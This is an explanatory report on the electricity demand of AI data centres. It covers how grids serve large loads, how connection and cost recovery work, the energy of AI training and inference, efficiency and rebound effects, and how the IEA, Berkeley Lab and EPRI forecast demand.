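# The electricity demand of AI data centres: effects on grids, fossil generation and the risk of overbuilding

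## How electricity grids serve a data centre

A data centre is a building or campus of computer servers with its own power supply and cooling. Companies train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centres on chips called accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the arithmetic the models need. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and projections, reports on its *Artificial intelligence* page that data centres of every kind used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025.

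That share is small but growing fast. Much of the growth is in the United States, and the demand is concentrated in particular towns and on particular substations. US utilities are planning power plants and power lines that will last for decades to serve an industry that is only a few years old. Whether the grid can keep up, and who pays if the demand never comes, depends first on how electricity is supplied.

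### Power, energy and load factor

Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity, and energy is the amount used over a period. A megawatt (MW) of power is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. A site that draws 1 GW for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour of energy. National totals are usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to 1,000 gigawatt-hours.

According to the IEA, a traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 MW, and a large AI data centre can draw more than 100 MW. Most of the biggest belong to hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, that run very large data centres worldwide. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid engineers, describes hyperscale sites as generally 500 MW or larger.

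No site draws its maximum all year. The load factor is average power use divided by maximum power use, and it turns a figure in gigawatts into one in terawatt-hours. For a campus with a maximum of 1 GW and a load factor of 80%, over the 8,760 hours of a year:

1 GW × 0.80 × 8,760 hours = 7,008 gigawatt-hours, or about 7 TWh.

In the IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh (2026) give data centres a load factor of 75% to 90%, based on data from large sites in the United Kingdom. That is high compared with most households, which use far more power at some hours than at others. Spencer and Singh also warn against confusing load factor with the use of nameplate capacity, which is average power divided by the maximum power the site is rated to draw. Operators fill their halls with servers gradually and often reserve a bigger grid connection than they need at first. If the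 "1 GW campus" never draws more than 600 MW, the same 80% load factor gives 4.2 TWh a year, not 7 TWh.

Comparisons with homes need similar care because a home draws more power at peak hours than on average. ERCOT (2026), which operates most of the Texas grid, equates 75 MW with 18,750 homes, or 4 kW each, because it counts homes during its peak hours. In *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, Osmonbekov (2026) equates 1 GW with 750,000 homes, or 1.3 kW each, which is closer to a year-round average. The second measure gives three times as many homes for the same campus.

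### Inside a data centre

Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage to roughly 11,000 to 15,000 volts for distribution around the buildings, then to about 400 volts for the rows of server racks. Power supplies in the racks convert the electricity to the direct current that chips use. Nearly all of it ends up as heat, which the cooling system has to remove.

Servers use about 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre on average, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Data storage uses about 5%, and network equipment up to 5%. Cooling's share varies most, from about 7% at an efficient hyperscale site to over 30% at a poorly run company data centre.

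The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity used by a data centre divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. Meier and colleagues cite an industry average of about 1.56, which has not improved since 2020, and Google's reported figure of 1.09 for its own sites. Out of 1 GW from the grid, about 640 MW reaches the computers at a PUE of 1.56, and about 917 MW at 1.09. PUE does not measure how well the computers use that power.

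The accelerators in an AI data centre use electricity for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model, which is a very large set of numbers, by adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the model performs well on a huge body of text, images or other data. Thousands of accelerators may work in step on one training job for weeks or months. Inference is the day-to-day use of the finished model. When a person types a question or a program sends a request, the accelerators compute the answer while the model's numbers stay fixed.

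Training and inference affect the grid differently, partly because of their timing. Inference runs when users make requests, and a data centre operator cannot delay it until a quieter hour without making them wait. Training can pause because no user is waiting for an immediate result, but it can also start or stop with very little warning to the grid operator. Meier and colleagues class the power draw of training as highly variable and that of inference as moderately variable.

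Backup power also varies between data centres. Most have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), made up of batteries and electronics, that takes over at once when the grid voltage fails. *Large Loads* gives typical running times of one to two minutes at hyperscale sites, five minutes at cloud sites and at those that rent space to several companies, and 10 to 15 minutes at sites with financial customers. The batteries only have to last until backup generators start. The generators then usually run for at least 20 to 30 minutes before the site can return to the grid. Training centres often have no UPS for their computers, because batteries for the whole site would cost more than the work lost in a power failure is worth. They save the model's state at intervals, as a checkpoint, and lose only the work done since the last one.

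### Balance, peaks and reserves

A grid stores very little electricity, so power plants have to produce what customers are using at that moment. Most plants do this with heavy rotating generators that all turn in step. When customers draw more power than the plants are producing, the extra energy comes from the generators' rotation, which slows them down. The frequency of the current then falls below its target, which is 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe. When demand suddenly drops, the frequency rises. If it moves too far from the target in either direction, protective equipment disconnects plants or customers to prevent damage, and the disconnections can spread into a blackout.

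In much of the United States, a regional grid operator keeps electricity supply and demand in balance. PJM covers 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., including the data-centre cluster of Northern Virginia. ERCOT covers most of Texas. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity markets, including PJM's, while the state of Texas oversees ERCOT. According to FERC, an operator schedules power plants a day ahead using a demand forecast, then adjusts the schedule during the day, often every 5 to 15 minutes.

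A grid needs enough plants to meet its peak load, the highest demand at any moment in a season or year. ERCOT's record peak is 85,508 MW, set on 10 August 2023. Texas needed enough plants and lines for that hour, although some of them stand idle for most of the year. Spencer and Singh estimate that capital cost recovery for plants and networks makes up 40% to 60% of the total cost of a power system. Those costs barely change with output, so the cost per unit of electricity depends heavily on how much the system sells.

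When a grid has spare capacity, a data centre that runs day and night can benefit other customers by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more sales. However, it also draws power at the peak hour. Once the spare capacity is used up, nearly every megawatt of new data-centre load requires another megawatt of capacity, unless the site agrees to cut its use at peak times.

Each megawatt that a data centre adds to peak demand requires slightly more than a megawatt of generating capacity, because planners keep a reserve margin, which is the capacity above the expected peak load as a percentage of that peak. The margin protects against plant breakdowns and heatwaves worse than forecast. Suppose a grid expects a peak of 100 GW and has 115 GW of capacity, a margin of 15%. If data centres add 10 GW to the peak and nobody builds a new plant, the grid can still meet its expected peak with 5 GW to spare,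 but the margin falls to 4.5%, and a few large plants failing during the peak would use it up. Restoring the 15% margin takes 11.5 GW of new capacity.

### Getting connected

A large load is a single customer big enough to need its own grid study, whereas a shop or a house can usually just connect to a nearby line. The threshold ranges from about 20 MW to the 75 MW that ERCOT uses. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a guideline from the body that sets reliability standards for North America, includes any commercial or industrial site whose demand could endanger the wider grid, rather than setting a threshold in MW.

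To request a connection, the developer tells the utility or grid operator where the site is, how much power it will need and how quickly its demand will rise. Engineers then simulate the grid with the new load to find out whether lines would overload or voltages sag, including when another line or plant is out of service. The study produces a list of upgrades, such as a new substation or a heavier line. Who pays for these upgrades varies from place to place. Spencer and Singh distinguish a shallow charge, which covers only the customer's direct link to the grid, from a deep charge, which also covers reinforcements further upstream. After construction and testing, the utility switches the connection on, a step called energisation. Demand then rises in stages as the owner installs more servers.

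ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, used to study large customers' connection requests one at a time, and each new project could force it to redo the studies of others that were further along. In June 2026 Texas regulators approved a system in which ERCOT studies projects in batches. Applications for the first batch closed in July 2026. ERCOT plans to tell each developer in spring 2027 how much power the grid can reliably supply to its project. Some may be offered only part of what they requested, or a place in a later batch. Developers then have until about June to put up financial security and prove that they control the site. The final plan of grid upgrades is due that autumn, more than a year after applications closed. One reason for requiring financial security is that many projects in connection queues may never be built.

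Building the data centre itself is quick by comparison. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, described the result to Osmonbekov as a "mismatch in timing". Estimates of how long each part takes look like this:

| | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 1–2 years | Spencer and Singh |
| Data centre (2025 estimate) | 2–3 years | IEA |
| Delivery of a transformer | 2–3 years | Spencer and Singh |
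| Delivery of a gas turbine | about 5 years | Spencer and Singh |
| Grid connection | up to 5–10 years in many places | Spencer and Singh |
| US power project, from connection request to operation | median of 5 years | Osmonbekov, from Berkeley Lab data |

These times overlap, since a company can order a turbine while it waits for a permit, so adding them up would exaggerate the delay. Data centres are still faster to build than transmission lines. A data centre stands on one piece of land, usually with one developer in charge, and consists of repeated blocks that builders already know how to put up. A transmission line may cross hundreds of properties and several jurisdictions, any of which can delay it. Gramlich adds that the American industry got out of practice during roughly 25 years in which demand hardly grew.

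He thinks data centres will probably wait for a connection, or accept a provisional one that the operator can interrupt when the grid is short of power. He does not expect widespread blackouts as the first consequence, because utilities generally refuse to connect customers they cannot serve reliably.

### Who carries the cost of a new plant

A power plant begun today to supply a data centre will need decades of income, and the source of that income varies by state.

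In many US states, one regulated utility owns both the power plants and the lines. The National Governors Association's *Electricity Markets* explains that the utility must serve every customer in its area, and in return a state commission approves its investments, rate of return and prices. The commission sets prices so that ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay for the grid through their bills, cover the utility's running costs, the gradual repayment of its investments, and a return on the amount not yet repaid.

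Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a gas plant with a 40-year life and the commission allows a 7% return. In the first year, ratepayers owe $25 million in repayment and $70 million in return, plus the cost of fuel. They owe the first two amounts even if the plant hardly runs. A commission can refuse to pass on spending that it judges imprudent, but ratepayers normally keep paying for a plant that looked sensible when the commission approved it.

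Other states have separated power generation from local delivery, and plant owners there have to earn their money in the wholesale market. In an example from FERC, plant A offers 600 MW at $50 per megawatt-hour, B offers 300 MW at $100 and C offers 150 MW at $150. The grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first, and the most expensive offer it needs sets the price for all of them. When demand is 975 MW, all three plants run and each receives $150 per megawatt-hour. When demand is 825 MW, the price is $100 and C sells nothing. An investor who built C expecting new data centres cannot recover the loss from ratepayers if the data centres are not built.

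Customers in a market carry the opposite risk, that too little is built. If the data centres appear and nobody has built C, the grid in the example is 75 MW short. PJM tries to prevent this with a capacity market, an auction that pays plant owners in advance for being available in a future year. ERCOT has no capacity market and relies on high prices when supply is tight to attract investment.

The two systems also overlap, because local wires remain a regulated business even where generation is competitive. Ratepayers can therefore still end up paying for a substation built for a data centre that never opens. Virginia's largest utility, Dominion Energy, belongs to PJM but also recovers the costs of its own power plants through regulated rates. If a utility like Dominion built the $1 billion gas plant for a data centre that closed after five years, $875 million of the investment would still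 be unrecovered. Any sales into PJM's markets would reduce the loss, and the state commission would decide how much of the rest other customers have to cover.

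## From computation to electricity: training and serving AI models

A data centre's power draw depends on how many accelerators it runs and how hard they work. Four numbers determine it:

facility power = number of accelerators × power per accelerator × utilisation × PUE

The power per accelerator includes its share of the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and network links. Nvidia's H100 chip has a maximum rating of 700 watts, or about 1.4 kW with the equipment around it. Utilisation here means average power draw as a share of the rated maximum. It doesn't measure useful work, because a chip that is waiting for data still draws power. Multiplying by PUE adds cooling and electrical losses, and multiplying by the running time then gives the energy.

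### The energy of a training run

Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days (2,400 hours) on 100,000 accelerators at 1.4 kW each, with 80% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2:

100,000 × 1.4 kW × 0.80 × 1.2 = 134.4 MW

134.4 MW × 2,400 hours = 322,560 megawatt-hours, or about 0.32 TWh.

That is close to a published estimate for a real model, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. To get from chip-hours to electricity, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's 700 watts by 2.03 for other computing hardware and by a PUE of 1.2, then assumes that average draw was about three quarters of the peak. The number of chip-hours is the weakest input, because Epoch AI had to infer it largely from xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

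Newer chips draw more power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,944 watts of server power for each of Nvidia's GB300 chips, plus about 14% for switches and other equipment outside the servers. Putting that into the example raises the energy by more than half:

| | Example | Grok 4 (Epoch AI) | Example with GB300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | 240 million | 246 million | 240 million |
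| Power per accelerator | 1.4 kW | 1.42 kW | 2.2 kW |
| Utilisation | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Energy | 0.32 TWh | 0.31 TWh | 0.51 TWh |

The newer chips also do more work per hour. Epoch AI rates the GB200, a close relative of the GB300, at 2.53 times the theoretical speed of an H100 at 1.44 times the power. On GB200s, the computation in the first column would take about 0.19 TWh. Developers have generally used such gains to train larger models. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

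A grid connection has to cover the site's peak draw, which is well above the average. Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.4 for a site running at full load. On that basis, the 100,000 GB300s would need about 310 MW at peak, compared with an average of 213 MW over the training run.

Dror Poleg's chart *Frontier training power draw*, which uses Epoch AI's database up to August 2026, puts the largest estimated training run at just over 100 MW. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI, projects that the largest single runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. Reaching even 4 GW from 100 MW in 2026 would require power draw to grow about 2.5 times a year, faster than the annual doubling that Epoch AI reports for recent years. If the projection is right, either growth will have to speed up or the database is missing larger runs that developers have not described.

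At 0.32 TWh, one training run uses less than 0.1% of the electricity all data centres used in 2025. Training as a whole uses much more because companies also run many experiments and keep training new models.

### The energy of a request

The total energy used for inference is the energy per request multiplied by the number of requests. Google has published the most complete measurement of energy per request. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded the power that Google's machines drew while serving its Gemini assistant. They divided the energy by the number of prompts to get 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for the median text prompt in May 2025, which is what a 100-watt television uses in about nine seconds.

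The accelerators used 0.14 Wh of this, and the processors and memory beside them used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines, which Google keeps ready for surges and breakdowns, added 0.02 Wh, and cooling and electrical losses together added another 0.02 Wh. The figure excludes training, data storage, outside networks and the user's own device.

To find the median, the researchers calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. It describes a typical prompt fairly well, but multiplying it by the number of prompts gives a poor estimate of Google's total because it leaves out most of the effect of the energy-intensive prompts.

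Other figures for chatbots are similar. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh, but did not explain what that covered. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 0.6 Wh for answering a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Spencer and Singh assume a generous 1 Wh per query and 10 billion queries a day, about the number of internet searches worldwide. Those queries would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of data centres' consumption.

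### Why the estimates differ

Older estimates were much higher. In a widely cited 2023 calculation, Alex de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT prompt used about 3 Wh. Estimates can vary even for the same model. Elsworth and colleagues found that two benchmarks of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) differed by a factor of six, at roughly 0.3 and 1.7 Wh per prompt.

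Estimates differ partly because studies count different things. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the accelerators, and only in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, their figure for the median prompt fell from 0.24 Wh to 0.10 Wh. Many benchmarks count only the accelerators because their power is easy to read from the chip. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), which does this for Nvidia's H100 and B200, estimates that accelerators use 50% to 70% of a data centre's energy. Estimates also depend on cooling. At a site with a PUE of 1.45 instead of Google's 1.09, the 0.24 Wh prompt would take about 0.32 Wh.

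Batching can make a larger difference. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read the model's parameters from memory, but one reading can serve many users at once, so operators process requests in batches. The AI Energy Score benchmark runs one request at a time to keep its comparisons consistent, so its results don't include this saving. A service with few users may also have to run requests one at a time, because waiting to fill a batch would delay its answers.

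*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) models the energy used by a request as a fixed amount plus an amount for each step of generation. If the fixed part were 100 joules and each token added 1 joule, an answer of 100 tokens would take 200 joules, or 2 joules per token, while one of 1,000 tokens would take 1,100 joules, or 1.1 per token. The longer answer uses more energy in total but less per token, so ranking AI models by energy per token can favour wordy ones.

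Outsiders cannot meter closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates their energy use by measuring open models on known hardware and matching each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it. The estimates include idle capacity and assume a PUE of 1.45. The matching is the weak point, because two models can respond at similar speeds but use different amounts of energy if they run on different chips and with different batch sizes. The dashboard also assumes the same number of tokens for every model, so it doesn't capture the extra energy a model uses when it writes longer answers.

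### Reasoning, video and agents

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and every token of that chain uses energy. An agent goes further. It plans a task, calls other software, reads the results and tries again, often sending much of its earlier work back through the model at each step. Spencer and Singh compare these uses for one open model with 70 billion parameters, counting only the electricity of the accelerators:

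| Use of the same model | Energy | Multiple of plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text answer | 0.05 Wh | 1 |
| Agent task, no reasoning | 1.14 Wh | about 23 |
| Text answer with reasoning | 7.6 Wh | about 150 |
| Agent task with reasoning | 50 Wh | about 1,000 |

The two text figures come from the AI Energy Score benchmark. Spencer and Singh calculated the agent figures from them, assuming four to six model calls per task, and describe the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. The figures support the IEA's statement that reasoning, video and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text tasks.

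The multiple can be much smaller than 150. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of models for the German public sector, compared reasoning models with ordinary models of similar size. The reasoning models used 14.3 times more energy in the smallest pair, 3.7 times more in a middle-sized pair and 1.7 times more in the largest. Because each pair consists of two different models, the comparison is less clean than switching reasoning on and off in one model.

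The choice of model also affects energy use. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that accelerators running open models that score above 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, used between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware.

Images and video need more computation than text because the model has to produce a whole picture, or a long series of pictures that fit together, and usually refines its output over many passes. Spencer and Singh estimate that a high-resolution image may take ten times as much energy as a short text answer, and that a video takes hundreds to thousands of times as much, depending on its length and resolution.

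Coding agents are the best-documented heavy use of AI. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) argues that a session with Anthropic's Claude Code should use orders of magnitude more energy than the "median query" in companies' announcements. *The real energy use of agentic AI*, an article on the climate website Skeptical Science, supports this by multiplying the token counts in one user's logs by published energy factors. It estimates that the user's median session consumed about 0.6 kWh, as much as roughly 2,500 of Google's median prompts, and that an average day consumed 3 kWh, about a tenth of an American household's daily use.

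These estimates are for one heavy user, and the range for a session is 0.25 to 1.2 kWh. Most of that uncertainty concerns text that the agent repeatedly sends back to the model. The service caches its earlier calculations to avoid redoing them, but it is uncertain how much energy reading from the cache uses. The author tried values from 1% to 25% of the energy used to process new text.

Agents also remove a natural limit on demand, the number of answers a person can read in a day. They can run all night unattended.

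### Efficiency and the rebound effect

The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Elsworth and colleagues report a 33-fold fall in the energy used by the median Gemini prompt in the year to May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to model improvements and 1.4 to better use of machines. Some of the gain comes from serving people with smaller models, so the 33-fold fall does not measure the improvement in running the same model.

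Hardware improves more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the gain in chips' energy efficiency at roughly 40% a year. Better cooling offers a smaller, one-time saving. Lowering a site's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts its electricity use by a quarter, but Google's sites already have so little overhead that eliminating it would save only another 8%.

Yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. If the energy for each task fell to a tenth, the amount of work must have grown about 15-fold (15 × 0.1 = 1.5). This estimate is rough because AI data centres also train models. According to the IEA, the major model providers reported three times as many active users and five times the revenue over about the same period. At a tenth of the energy per task, three times as many users doing the same things would have used 70% less electricity than before, so most of the growth must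 have come from heavier use per person, new kinds of tasks and training.

A small share of energy-intensive tasks can cancel the savings from making simple requests more efficient. Suppose a service answers 1 billion simple requests a day at 0.3 Wh each, using 300 megawatt-hours. A year later, a simple request takes 0.03 Wh and the number of requests has tripled. The service would use 90 megawatt-hours a day if all the requests were still simple, but 989 if 1% were agent tasks that each took 1,000 times as much energy as a simple request. Daily use would return to 300 megawatt-hours if about one request in 430 were an agent task.

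The rebound effect is the share of an expected energy saving that is lost when greater efficiency makes a service cheaper and people use more of it. If the energy needed for a task falls from 10 units to 1, the expected saving is 9 units. If people then do the task three times as often, they use 3 units and save 7, so the rebound is 2 out of 9, or 22%. If they do it 15 times as often, they use 15 units, more than before, and the rebound is 156%. A rebound above 100% is often called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal use.

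Spencer and Singh see this dynamic in AI, where lower costs encourage wider use. Its strength is hard to judge. Only growth caused by greater efficiency counts as rebound, but people also use AI more because it has become more capable and because companies have built it into search engines and office software. The IEA's figures do not separate these causes.

Another reason to doubt that efficiency will reduce electricity demand soon is that companies have already bought expensive accelerators and want to keep them busy. While customers are waiting for capacity, a more efficient model lets the same accelerators answer more requests, and the load on the grid barely changes. Efficiency would lower the load only if companies ran out of profitable work for their accelerators or bought fewer of them. Kauf (2026) says in *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the IEA, that the projected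 growth in AI's electricity use depends on new uses such as agents. If those uses grow less than expected, efficiency gains could leave the industry with more computing capacity than it needs.

### What companies disclose

Companies say little about how they divide their computing power between training, experiments and inference. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used more of its computing power in 2024 for research and development, which includes training, than for serving users. In 2025 the split was about even. Anthropic devoted most of its 2025 computing budget to research and training.

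Ostrovsky reports that final training runs made up less than 25% of research and development computing at each of three companies, OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. If that share held at OpenAI in 2025, final runs took less than an eighth of all its computing. An estimate like the one for Grok 4 therefore leaves out most of the energy used to develop a new model.

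Spencer and Singh, by contrast, write that AI's energy use has already "shifted decisively from training to inference", but they do not give a percentage. Both accounts could be right, because many companies run AI models without developing leading ones, and their computing goes mostly to inference. Inference accounted for about three fifths of the energy Google used for machine learning, according to a company figure for 2022 or earlier.

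Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per prompt accounts for only a small part of OpenAI's estimated electricity use for inference. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over time in units of power: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If capacity grew evenly through 2025, it averaged 1.25 GW. With 80% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2, that comes to about 10.5 TWh for the year, of which inference would have taken about 5 TWh. ChatGPT was handling 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, which at 0.34 Wh each would use 0.31 TWh a year, or about 6% of the inference total.

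The assumptions are rough, but even if utilisation were half as high, the prompts would account for only about 12%. The rest could be image and video generation, business customers' use of OpenAI's models, or idle machines. Altman's average may also leave out some of the energy. Spencer and Singh raise the same problem for the whole industry. They say that simple text accounts for very little of the capacity companies are planning, and that no company that has published a per-query figure has said how it will divide that capacity among other uses.

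Regulators do not yet collect the missing information either. *From Chips to Grids*, a report by the European think tank interface, notes that monitoring in Europe covers PUE and total electricity use but not how intensively operators use their AI hardware. On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey of data centres of 1 MW or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of respondents at 1,400. The agency wants to replace estimates of data centres' power use with figures from the sites, and is taking comments until 26 January 2027.

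## How much electricity data centres use, and how it is forecast

Few countries require data centre operators to report their electricity use, so every worldwide total is an estimate. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. In April 2026 it projected about 950 TWh for 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 gives roughly 1,000 TWh in a scenario based on governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

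Electricity use outside data centres is growing too. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts the world total at 28,600 TWh in 2025, and the IEA expects about 33,600 TWh in 2030. Under the April projection, data centres' share of that total would rise from a little over 1.5% to around 3%.

Most of the growth in the world's electricity demand comes from sources other than data centres. According to the IEA, data centres added 70 TWh in 2025, out of total growth of about 800 TWh. The agency forecasts that world demand will grow by about 5,400 TWh between 2025 and 2030. Data centres account for less than a tenth of that, and transport, mainly electric vehicles, for more than a tenth. Cooling, heat pumps and data centres together add about 1,300 TWh, of which cooling and heat pumps make up over 800 TWh. Industry accounts for most of the rest.

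### Where the load is

The picture changes from country to country. Spencer and Singh break the April projection down by region (in TWh):

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2030 | Growth, 2025–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 154 | 224 | 426 | 1.9 times |
| China | 84 | 117 | 277 | 2.4 times |
| Europe | 66 | 72 | 114 | 1.6 times |
| Rest of the world | 56 | 72 | 128 | 1.8 times |
| World | 360 | 485 | 945 | 1.9 times |

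Data centres already use roughly 5% of US electricity, and the IEA expects them to account for about half of the growth in US demand to 2030. China's data centres are growing faster, but they make up a much smaller share of the country's demand growth because the rest of its economy is adding so much. They are expected to add 160 TWh, about 6% of China's total expected increase of 2,600 TWh, which is roughly the European Union's current consumption.

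China's figure is also hard to predict because the state has both encouraged and discouraged construction. In 2025 it registered 42 computing clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs each, and it has upgraded the fibre network linking data centres in the west to users in the east. Yet Spencer and Singh note that senior officials, including the president, have warned against building too many data centres, and that developers have cancelled many projects.

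Within countries, data centres are clustered in certain areas, where they can use 20% to 30% of the electricity. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. EPRI estimates that they used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023. Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres and a dense fibre-optic network, and nearly every project planned there is in or right beside the existing cluster.

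Spencer and Singh define a cluster as at least 500 MW of data centres within a radius of 100 km. About 60% of the world's data centre capacity is in such clusters today, and the share will pass 65% when the sites now under construction open. Texas is getting several new clusters, around Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Austin.

### Counting servers

The IEA builds its estimates from the number of servers that manufacturers ship, a method that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed over two decades. Market research firms supply the shipment figures. The modellers add up past shipments, remove servers that have reached the end of their assumed lifetime, and estimate the average power of those still running:

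average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

Utilisation here is the share of a server's computing capacity that is in use. A server that draws 2 kW when idle and 10 kW at most would draw an average of 2 + 0.60 × (10 − 2) = 6.8 kW at 60% utilisation. At a hyperscale site with a PUE of 1.13, that becomes 7.7 kW, or about 67 megawatt-hours a year. A million such servers would use 67 TWh. The modellers do the same calculation for storage and network equipment, and repeat it for hyperscale sites, shared sites and companies' own data centres in each region.

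This is the best available method because a server has to exist before it can use electricity, and only a few companies make the chips. It still depends on assumptions that are hard to check. The IEA applies US estimates of server lifetimes, power and utilisation to the whole world. The regional split relies partly on market revenues and an index of how digital each economy is, so the world total is more reliable than the figure for any one country. A server can also wait months after leaving the factory for a building with power.

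Small changes in the assumptions can noticeably change a forecast. The IEA expects the average PUE to fall from 1.38 in 2025 to 1.29 in 2030. If it stayed at 1.38, data centres with the same computers would use about 1,010 TWh in 2030 instead of the forecast 945 TWh.

### Projects, spending and satellite images

A simpler way to forecast demand is to add up the projects that developers have announced. In the UK, 140 proposed schemes could need 50 GW between them, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. The IEA projects 27 GW for the whole of Europe in 2030. Developers in the Middle East have proposed almost 10 GW. The region has about 0.4 GW today, and the IEA expects only 0.7 GW by 2030. That forecast would be far too low if even one of the gigawatt-scale projects opened on time.

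Many announced projects will never open, and those that do will not draw their full rated power. In the IEA's model, data centres use on average 48% of their installed capacity. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA's November outlook covers 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. These sites would use 438 TWh a year at full capacity, but 210 TWh at 48%. Forecasts that utilities build from customers' connection requests have the same problems, and can also count a project more than once because a developer may file several requests for it.

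Forecasters can also start from spending. Spencer and Singh put the cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre, including its computers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. At that price, the $715 billion that leading hyperscalers and newer cloud companies plan to invest in 2026 would pay for 14 to 18 GW of capacity. Longer forecasts of spending vary widely. Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, cites Citigroup's projection that large technology companies will put over $2.8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the end of 2029, and an estimate from Brookings of $10.3 trillion for US investment from 2025 to 2032. At $45,000 per kilowatt, Citigroup's figure would pay for 62 GW and Brookings's for 229 GW. The two cover different companies and years, and "AI infrastructure" may include things other than data centres. The conversion is also unreliable when prices change, because a rise in the price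 of memory chips, for example, increases spending without adding capacity.

Extending past growth rates is riskier still, as forecasters of the internet's electricity use found after 1999. The insurance broker Howden, also cited by Arshad, considered a scenario in which US data centres keep growing at current rates but take no more than their present share of grid capacity, about 5%. It calculated that by 2030 they would need to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 GW, from outside the grid. That implies a total of 190 GW, nearly twice the IEA's 100 GW for the United States. Howden itself thinks this scenario is unlikely.

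Satellite images show what developers are building. The IEA followed 21 large AI data centres in the United States, with planned capacities of 600 MW to 5 GW each, and estimated from the completed floor space that their installed capacity had tripled in 18 months to more than 6 GW. The images are good evidence that these projects are real, but they cannot show how many servers are inside or how heavily they are used. Floor space is also an unreliable guide to power. A rack of Nvidia's 2020 chips drew about 13 kW and one of its current Blackwell chips draws about 130 kW, so a hall of the same size can need ten times as much electricity. Because a data centre can be running within two to three years, images taken in 2026 will also miss many of the sites that could open by 2030.

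### How the American forecasts compare

The United States has more independent estimates of data centre electricity use than any other country, and they differ even for past years. For 2023, Berkeley Lab's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* gives 176 TWh, the IEA 154 TWh, and EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024) 152 TWh. Berkeley Lab and the IEA used much the same method.

| | Year | US data centres (TWh) | What sets the range |
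|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab (2024) | 2028 | 325–580 | Shipments of AI servers, how hard they run, type of cooling |
| EPRI (2024) | 2030 | 196–404 | Growth of 3.7% to 15% a year from 2023 |
| IEA (April 2026) | 2030 | 426 | Central projection only |

Berkeley Lab projects that data centres will use between 6.7% and 12% of US electricity in 2028, up from 1.9% in 2018. The upper figure is often quoted alone, as "up to 12%". Assuming steady growth, the IEA's projection for the United States implies about 330 TWh in 2028, close to the bottom of Berkeley Lab's range.

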